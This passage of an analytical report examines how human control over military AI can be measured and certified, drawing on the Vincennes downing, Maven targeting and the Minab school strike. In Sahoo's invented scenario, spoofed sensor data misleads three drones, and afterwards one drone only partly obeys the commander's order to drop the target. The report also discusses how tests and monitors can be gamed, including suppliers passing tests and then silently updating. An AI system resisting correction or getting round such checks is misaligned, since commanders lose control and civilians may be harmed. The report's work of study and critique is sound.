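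The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Shortly before the launch, a petty officer reported that the plane was descending and speeding up, although his console should have shown a climb. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. Captain Rogers, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, decided to fire within about 30 seconds of the first report of a descent. The large screens he relied on couldn't display altitude in real time.

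The tapes also showed that the first public account was wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. It was actually climbing inside the corridor.

But the tapes couldn't show why the petty officer reported a descent. A Navy medical team suggested that stress and the conviction that a fighter was attacking had led him to disregard readings that didn't fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers another explanation. The ship's computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about the old number, the crew correctly told him that the Navy jet was descending. So a useful log must show which track each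 person asked about, as well as what the sensors measured.

The tapes also couldn't show how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, wrote that it "may have been pivotal" and censured the adviser for not checking it. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report had determined the decision. He recommended withdrawing the censure, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Both officers defended Rogers's decision given the information he had. They couldn't know how much the report contributed without knowing what Rogers would have done if someone had told him the aircraft was climbing.

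The inquiry contains better evidence of judgement from about two minutes earlier. Rogers's adviser asked to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but Rogers held back because the ship had detected no radar signals from it that would have confirmed it was a fighter. He rejected a recommendation and gave a reason that investigators could check.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. War on the Rocks reports that Claude, working inside the Maven Smart System, generated the targets, but The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps identify points of interest and doesn't directly create targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture. Maven also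 identified the unit best placed to strike each target and drafted plans of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Stanley and Cooper know the system, but both have reasons to defend it. In these statements, neither says how many people reviewed the targets or how long they spent.

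A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each reviewer may have had much more or much less time than that. If $N$ reviewers each work $h$ hours, and $k$ of them must check each of $D$ targets, the average time per check is

$$t=\frac{N\,h}{k\,D}.$$

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives figures that show how widely $N$ can vary. A US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 support staff. The table applies those numbers to 1,000 targets, as if everyone in the cell reviewed targets.

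| Reviewers | Hours each | Checks per target | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 43 seconds |
| 20 | 12 | 1 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 12 | 2 | 7 minutes |
| 2,000 | 12 | 1 | 24 hours |

The reviews may also have begun long before the first strike. Planners can spend months on a list of targets and then hit them all in a day, so the rate of strikes doesn't reveal the rate of decisions. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. War on the Rocks reports that intelligence officials want Maven to support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 reviewers divided those decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each.

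Averages can also hide hurried approvals. A reviewer who approves 50 targets in a 12-hour shift averages about 14 minutes on each. But if she spends 70 minutes on each of the first ten, she has 30 seconds for each of the other 40.

To show whether reviewers exercised judgement, a log would need to record when each reviewer opened and closed each file, which images and documents they opened, and how old those were. It would also need to record how many other cases were waiting and how long the reviewer had been on duty. If several people signed, the log should show whether each later signer checked the evidence or only saw the earlier signatures. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

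### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016. The school also had its own website.

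More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon hasn't published an answer. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, unnamed sources said the Pentagon intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

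Most of what is known of its findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. No one from the teams that assess civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike. Some Central Command staff relied on Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added tools to Maven that look for such inconsistencies.

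Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a different account, citing former military officials who blamed outdated data that people had fed into Maven. The two accounts are compatible if staff supplied an old record and then trusted the software to notice that it was old. Nothing published so far shows that an AI system chose the school by itself.

The case also shows that an approval can prove little about the reviewer's judgement. Semafor points out that a reviewer with the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target without comparing new satellite images with old ones. The reviewer could have read the whole file, spent an hour on it and been free to refuse, yet still have approved the strike. If the log listed the checks done on each target, investigators could see whether anyone had compared the images, and whether each group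 had left that job to another.

### An experiment with cadets

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had some university education.

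Each person saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shapes of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then usually offered an answer, and the person could keep or change their own. The researchers deliberately made some of this advice wrong. They also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

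In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 percent for the public (143 of 1,592). These totals include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, don't overlap.

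Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These rates are probably misleading, because they seem to include people whose first answer was right and whose adviser agreed with them. Those people had no reason to switch, but the paper's coding would count them as rejecting the advice. The paper's total is 1,592 trials, close to the roughly 1,560 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (702 people, five easier rounds each, AI advice in four of the nine conditions). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

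The result on wrong advice is more convincing, but it doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the cadets were already better at the task. They averaged 77 percent in practice, while the public averaged 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but the groups may differ in other ways. The study also didn't test how cadets choose targets at the end of a long shift.

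The official inquiry into the Vincennes incident doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' claim that the crew rejected a machine's correct identification of an airliner. The ship's sensor data were accurate, but the system couldn't identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to do that themselves.

### A score for human control

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes measuring human control continuously during a mission. The Control Quality Score is for military AI agents, systems that interpret orders, make plans and act on them. It combines six measures, each between 0 and 1, and takes the lowest:

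$$\text{CQS}=\min(n_1,n_2,n_3,n_4,n_5,n_6).$$

Above 0.8 the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 the commander checks the agents more often. Below 0.6 the software allows only reversible actions. Below 0.4 each action needs explicit authorisation, and below 0.2 the agents switch to a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base.

In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight drones watch a river crossing. At minute 23 an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and three drones treat the data as genuine. At minute 28 the commander tells them to ignore the target, but one drone shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time away from it.

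| Measure | What it describes | Minute 0 | Minute 23 | Minute 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | How closely the drones' reading of an order matches the commander's meaning | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Correction | How much of an ordered change takes place | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Belief | How closely the drones' confidence in key assessments matches the commander's | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Irreversibility | How much of the budget for irreversible actions remains | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
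| Synchronisation | How recently the commander confirmed the drones' state | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Swarm | Share of drones that respond and follow orders | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Score** | **Lowest of the six** | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** |

The commander then resets the disobedient drone's beliefs about the target. The score rises to 0.71 at minute 33 and 0.86 at minute 45.

Under the minimum rule, five good measures can't hide a bad one. Sahoo claims that the rule also captures the combined effect of several failures, but in the scenario it doesn't. At minute 28 the belief measure alone sets the score at 0.58, so the score would have been the same even if the drone had obeyed completely.

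The arithmetic is also inconsistent. Sahoo divides the correction measure by a target of 1.0 at minutes 0 and 33, but by 0.6 at minute 28. If the target were 1.0 throughout, the lowest score would be 0.40 instead of 0.58, which would put it at the edge of the range where every action needs authorisation. No data support the boundaries between these ranges, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration.

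The measures of meaning and belief are harder to fix. To score interpretation, somebody has to put a number on the difference between two meanings. If the commander says "watch the crossing" and a drone also follows a lorry approaching it, the difference might be 0.1 or 0.4, depending on who designed the scale. In tests before deployment, a panel writes down what each order means, but nobody does this for orders given during a mission.

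The belief measure requires the commander to state a confidence level for every key assessment, and it treats any disagreement between the commander and the drones as a loss of control. If the enemy had also fooled the commander at minute 23, so that the commander believed the false data as firmly as the drones did, the belief measure would have risen from 0.64 to 1. The overall score would have improved from 0.64 to 0.85, which counts as normal.

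### Measuring the reviewers

Review time is the easiest measurement to collect, and it is most useful when it is very short, because nobody can check ten images and a legal note in three seconds. A long review proves much less, because a reviewer can leave the file open while doing something else. If the authority required at least two minutes per target, many approvals would probably come just after two minutes. Recording which images the reviewer opened helps, but people can click through images without looking at them.

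The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. If they approve 1,000 in a row, either the system is very good or they aren't checking its recommendations. But reviewers can also make poor decisions and have a plausible override rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer rejects 50, but only ten of those are wrong. The override rate matches the error rate, yet the reviewer has approved 40 wrong recommendations. A reviewer under pressure to look independent can also raise the rate by rejecting a few unimportant targets.

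The log should also record what happens after a refusal. If another officer usually approves a refused target an hour later without new evidence, refusals have little effect. Commanders can keep this pattern out of the log by verbally discouraging reviewers from entering refusals. To detect this, investigators would have to interview reviewers privately and check whether those who often refused lost their posts.

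Planted errors give the best evidence, because testers know the right answer. Testers mix an occasional false recommendation in with the real ones and record whether the reviewer rejects it, while a separate safeguard prevents anyone from firing on it. By the same calculation as for the vehicle detector, a reviewer would have to catch 29 out of 29 planted errors to show with 95 percent confidence that they catch at least 90 percent. If testers plant one error in every 50 recommendations, this takes 1,450 recommendations per reviewer. The results must also include how often the reviewer rejects correct recommendations, because someone who rejects everything catches every planted error.

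Reviewers can cheat by learning to recognise the planted files or by warning one another. A manufacturer that writes its own tests can make the errors obvious. Independent testers should therefore write the tests and base them on real mistakes. To test for a mistake like the one in Minab, they could give reviewers a file that lists a building as a barracks, and put the evidence that it is now a school in another database. This would show whether reviewers look beyond the file.

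## What would a full certificate contain, who would check it and when would it lapse?

A full certificate would cover one version of a system. It would set out each claim with its evidence and remaining doubts, name the people who checked it, and list the events that would make it lapse. A machine can check the proofs, the arithmetic and the version numbers, but people have to judge whether the assumptions fit the mission. For some claims, they need access that suppliers are reluctant to give.

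### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Part of the case for the patrol aircraft's containment claim might look like this:

- **Claim:** The aircraft stays inside its area.
- **Argument:** A verified guard takes over while the backup controller can still turn the aircraft away, so the claim holds whatever the learned controller commands.
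- **Evidence:** A proof of the guard's logic, flight tests of the backup, and measurements of position error.
- **Doubt:** An enemy could send the receiver false satellite signals.

The certificate needs an argument because sound evidence can still be irrelevant. For example, five hundred hours of uneventful flight provide little evidence about the guard if it never had to act.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would break the argument. A radar track showing the aircraft outside its area would contradict the claim. If the flight tests used an earlier autopilot, the claim might still be true, but the tests would no longer support it. The manufacturer can answer a defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim, or ask someone to accept the risk. If the doubt is about false satellite signals, the manufacturer could test the receiver against jammers or narrow the claim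 to exclude areas where the enemy has them.

Kapusta and colleagues organise this work into three phases. The programme first writes its claims and decides what evidence they need and who will review it. It then tests and improves the system until the stakeholders accept the case. Once the system is in service, the programme monitors it and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when it finds a risk it may not have anticipated.

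A single case covering both safety and security can expose gaps between specialists. A security team may look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks the machinery, so nobody asks whether a doctored image could cause a dangerous manoeuvre. If the case includes the claim that "the aircraft manoeuvres safely when someone tampers with its inputs", reviewers will notice that no evidence supports it.

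However, the framework is weak in that it lets system developers set the criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence, and it assigns no specific roles. Developers in a hurry could therefore choose criteria that are easy to meet. An authority that adopts the framework should set the criteria itself before testing begins.

### The patrol aircraft's certificate

In the table, "Ready" means engineers and testers could use present methods to fill the cell. "Partial" means they could fill some of it, leaving an important gap. The front page would also list the hash of every component, the operating domain, the expiry date and the official who accepts the remaining risk for each claim.

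| | Containment | Detection | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of guarantee | Ready: proof that the guard keeps the aircraft inside in winds up to 15 metres per second | Ready: at least 90% of vehicles found in trial conditions, with 95% statistical confidence | Partial: proof that the software forwards no report for action without approval, but no proof of judgement |
| Assumptions | Partial: control surfaces work; position error stays below 20 metres, even under jamming | Partial: mission images resemble trial images, whatever the enemy does | Partial: no shared logins, time to refuse, no way to bypass the ground station |
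| Runtime check | Partial: guard tests every command; inertial sensors expose sudden position jumps but can miss slow drift | Partial: light, altitude, share of uncertain images; a new camouflage net can go unnoticed | Ready: software blocks any request without a valid approval |
| Record kept | Ready: versions, positions, commands, guard status | Ready: images, scores, objects just below the reporting threshold | Ready: files opened, times, approvals, refusals |
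| Checker | Ready: proof-checking program, then the airworthiness authority | Partial: government test centre, if the supplier gives it access | Partial: inspectors from outside the command, who can plant errors but may miss verbal pressure on reviewers |
| Event that voids it | Ready: a crossing, or a change to the guard, airframe, sensors or boundary | Partial: a change to the weights or camera, or a new enemy tactic that nobody notices | Partial: new ground-station software, missed planted errors, or an unapproved use that leaves no entry |

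Eight of the 18 cells are ready. The records are the easiest part, and the assumptions are the hardest, because an enemy or a careless user can violate them after the authority has signed the certificate.

A certificate also becomes less reliable as it depends on more assumptions. If it depends on ten independent assumptions, and each has a 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 60 percent. An authority should therefore ask for fewer assumptions as well as better evidence for each.

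### What a machine can check

A program can verify a proof, compare hashes and confirm that no required document is missing. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies this kind of checking to software built around a language model. "Proof-carrying" means whoever produces a result attaches a proof for the recipient to check. The proofs cover calculations on the model's output, not the model itself.

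Suppose the language model that summarises the detector's reports makes ten statements of equal weight. A second model compares each one with the reports and marks it as supported, contradicted, both or neither. The software releases the summary only if

$$W^+\ge\theta_e\quad\text{and}\quad W^-+W^{\pm}\le\theta_r,$$

where $W^+$ is the share supported, $W^-$ the share contradicted, $W^{\pm}$ the share marked both, and $\theta_e$ and $\theta_r$ are chosen limits. Say the limits are 0.9 and 0.05. Nine statements are supported, but a report contradicts the tenth, "there are no houses nearby". The software blocks the summary because $W^-$ is 0.1. A system that counted only support would have released it.

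Lean, a widely used proof checker, can verify a proof that the software obeys this rule. But if the second model wrongly marks the statement about houses as supported, the software releases the summary and the proof is still valid.

Koomullil separates what Lean has checked from what the paper only specifies and what it assumes:

| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Compiled and checked | 22 types of certificate, including the release rule, limits on how far rewording shifts a search query, and conditions on each action by an AI agent |
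| Specified only | A summary card to accompany each answer; a stability bound for any number of processing stages |
| Assumed | A model judges support and contradiction correctly; the list of statements is complete; paraphrases keep their meaning; confidence scores for reasoning steps are sound; repeated samples are independent |

The last row lists the five assumptions that depend on models or people, which mathematics can't remove. The code also assumes some cryptographic properties and standard theorems without proof.

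The stability bound resembles the gain argument for the flight controller. If stage $i$ enlarges a change by at most $g_i$, and its decision can tolerate a change of $m_i$, the input can change by up to

$$B=\min_i\frac{m_i}{g_1g_2\cdots g_{i-1}}$$

without altering any decision. With margins of 1, 1.5 and 1.2, and gains of 2 and 3 in the first two stages, the three limits are 1, 0.75 and 0.2, so the input can change by up to 0.2. Lean has checked the two-stage version, but the general one still needs a compiled proof.

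In experiments on a public set of questions, the release rule caught every planted contradiction but wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6 percent of sound answers to catch every contradiction. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses before this run, so a test on new data would be stronger evidence.

In a simulated file system, Lean-checked conditions blocked 67 percent of planted unsafe actions, compared with 28 percent for a list of forbidden commands and a target of 95 percent. The proofs used no axioms, but a third of the unsafe actions still got through because the conditions people had written didn't cover them.

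Koomullil also says how often to retest the assumptions. The model that judges support needs a monthly test, and another whenever someone replaces it or changes the documents it works from. A certificate for the patrol's summaries should include these test dates, since an overdue test weakens the claim even if the software hasn't changed.

### A case that changes with the system

An assurance case written as a document can be out of date after the first patch. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes replacing the document with a graph of machine-readable assertions. Each assertion specifies a property, how testers measured it, the result, the conditions and the hash of the component it describes. When someone changes a component, the software rechecks only the assertions that depend on it.

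In Zhao's example, a monitoring service samples 1,000 answers from a chatbot and finds that the error rate has risen from 2 to 5 percent. The software alerts an engineer when the rate exceeds 3 percent and also reinstalls the previous version when it exceeds 4 percent, so in this case it does both.

This would be harder on a border patrol. With one vehicle every five hours, the aircraft would have to fly 5,000 hours to see 1,000 vehicles. Reinstalling the old detector could also help smugglers who had already learned to fool it.

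The rules for combining assertions also need checking. For two models that vote, Zhao suggests taking the lower of their robustness scores as a conservative estimate, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. But the models might fail on different images. If the first fails on 20 percent, the second fails on another 40 percent, and the vote can go wrong whenever they disagree, the pair might be right on only 40 percent of images.

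Zhao would handle questions of judgement with signed expert reviews. The software can block the installation of a new version until the review is complete, but an expert still has to do the review. The evidence for the whole approach is a prototype and the chatbot example, which is much simpler than an aircraft under attack.

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a signed permit that other software can read. It would list the system's permitted use, the version of the policy applied, any conditions, a hash of the evidence, an expiry date and whether an authority has revoked it. The authority could revoke it after a serious incident, if the evidence proved inaccurate or incomplete, if the system changed beyond its approved scope, or if the rules changed.

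The permit would depend on scores for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The scoring rule has a serious mistake, because "risk" is the expected probability and severity of harm, yet a system passes only if its risk score is high enough. Saparning presumably intends a higher score to mean lower risk, but a computer would apply the rule as written. The paper describes itself as a blueprint and reports no trial.

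The patrol aircraft would need a short-lived permit, because it can't receive a revocation while jammed. A 24-hour permit would limit the delay before a revocation takes effect. Its expiry should prevent the next take-off but not shut down an aircraft already in the air.

### What suppliers won't show

An air force needs different access to check different claims. It can verify containment without the learned controller's weights, because the guard works whatever that controller does. It can measure detection performance by running the detector on the air force's own images. But it needs the training data to confirm that the supplier hasn't trained on those images, and the weights to test the detector against the strongest attacks.

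Suppliers have reasons to refuse to share a model's weights and training data. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for its development. The training data may include licensed material or reveal methods to competitors. A leak could also help an enemy design attacks, so the air force has its own reason to restrict access. As a compromise, cleared assessors could test the model in a secure room and leave with only the results and the hashes.

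Silent changes to the model are easy to detect if the air force runs it on its own computers, because the hash changes, but much harder if the supplier hosts it. The air force can repeat 300 fixed questions every day and compare the answers. But if an update alters one answer in 1,000, there is about a 74 percent chance that none of those 300 answers will change.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that suppliers can affect military decisions by updating a model, restricting its use or withdrawing it. It cites the dispute in which the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after disagreements over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It proposes that the state own the software that assigns tasks, enforces limits, keeps logs and controls approvals. Commercial models would supply analysis, and the state would have the right to stay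 on a fixed version, return to an earlier one or change supplier.

This would protect the authorisation claim, but a replacement detector would still need its own trial. An air force that wants to change suppliers quickly therefore has to certify a second detector in advance. The argument is purely conceptual, and Wei and Shu keep their methods a trade secret, so outsiders can't check whether the design works.

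Contracts are the most practical way to get testers access to models. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, focus on "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts that the Pentagon used in 2025 to order prototypes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They propose that these contracts state what access, time and resources testers will have, how many tests they will run and what failure rates are acceptable. A supplier whose model failed would not receive the production contract. Pistillo and Stix also note that models built only for classified use will probably never be released, so outside researchers can't examine them.

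The two work for Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour and so has an interest in more testing. Their proposal is still sensible, because the government has the most leverage before it awards the production contract. That contract should keep the access rights and forbid unannounced updates, or the supplier could pass the tests and then change the model.

### Which changes void which claims

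If the evidence is modular, a change to one component need not void the whole certificate:

| Change | Containment | Detection | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained flight controller | Stands | Check camera movement | Stands |
| Retrained detector | Stands | Void until a new trial | Check that reviewers catch its errors |
| New camera | Check weight and drag | Void until a new trial | Check what reviewers see |
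| Patch to the guard | Void until engineers repeat the proof and tests | Stands | Stands |
| Patch to the ground station | Stands | Check how it displays reports | Void until approval tests pass |
| New patrol area | Check the boundary data | Void if the terrain is outside the operating domain | Stands |
| New language model for summaries | Stands | Stands | Check that reviewers catch its errors |

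These entries assume that the components are separate. If the detector and the guard share a processor, a slower detector could make the guard act too late. Engineers would have to give the guard its own processor or prove that it always gets enough computing time.

Sofia and colleagues call for incremental certification, which re-evaluates only the arguments that a change affects. This method requires links from every requirement and component to its evidence, tools that automatically find the affected evidence, and people who remain accountable for the decision. They want a demonstration between 2027 and 2029, so air forces should not plan certificate renewals around the method yet.

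### Can renewal keep pace?

Renewal can probably keep pace with weekly patches to conventional software if engineers can rerun the proofs and tests automatically. A patch that changes the specification takes longer because somebody has to decide whether the new requirement is right.

Learned models are harder to keep certified because they change often. Sofia and colleagues expect daily changes, and the Pentagon wants to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. A detector only slightly better than the 90 percent requirement needs a trial of about 1,300 vehicles, so with monthly updates testers would need about 43 new vehicles every day. A detector that finds 97 percent of vehicles would be much easier to recertify, with an 82 percent chance of passing a trial of only 100.

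Frequent renewal also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. Suppose every new version falls just short of 90 percent and has a 5 percent chance of passing its trial. The chance that at least one passes is 46 percent over 12 monthly versions and 93 percent over 52 weekly ones. An authority that renews more often therefore has to demand more confidence each time, which requires larger trials.

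Comparing versions can save some of this work. Suppose a trial has shown that the old detector finds at least 95 percent of vehicles. Engineers run both detectors on new images, and the new one misses 2 percent of the vehicles that the old one found. If both figures are reliable, the new detector finds at least 93.1 percent of vehicles (98 percent of 95 percent). People need to examine only the old detector's reports that the new one drops, instead of labelling every image.

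But the losses accumulate. If the next version loses another 2 percent, the lower limit falls to 91.2 percent, and a third such update reduces it to 89.4 percent. The authority could therefore allow two updates of this size before requiring a full trial. A new camera or an unfamiliar landscape would require a full trial immediately, because the old result wouldn't apply.

The expiry date should depend on how quickly the assumptions can become false. The guard's proof might last for years if nobody changes the aircraft, while the detector's result might need renewal each season. Void events should still end the certificate before its expiry date, since an enemy could start using a new net mid-season.

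### False confidence and paperwork

A certificate can make a dangerous system look safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after a fuel leak, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that preparing it had become a paperwork exercise.

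Machine-readable certificates could make paper compliance worse, because a program can easily check that a document exists but not that it is any good. Contrary to Saparning's claim, requiring certain kinds of evidence and checking the hashes doesn't prevent this, because a test report that was dishonest from the start still has a valid hash.

An air force relies on assumptions whether or not anyone writes them down. A certificate lets a commander see a gap they might otherwise miss, such as that the detector has never been tried against decoys, and decide whether to fly. Specific claims also make failures easier to correct. When Koomullil's checks let unsafe actions through, the log showed which conditions needed extending.

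That reply works only if reviewers look for faults and the authority can refuse approval. The authority could pay a separate team to find defeaters and list the unresolved ones on the certificate's front page. It could also plant mistakes in the assurance case, such as a test result from the wrong version. If the reviewers found 12 of 20 planted mistakes and 30 real ones, and both kinds were equally hard to find, they probably missed about 20 real ones.
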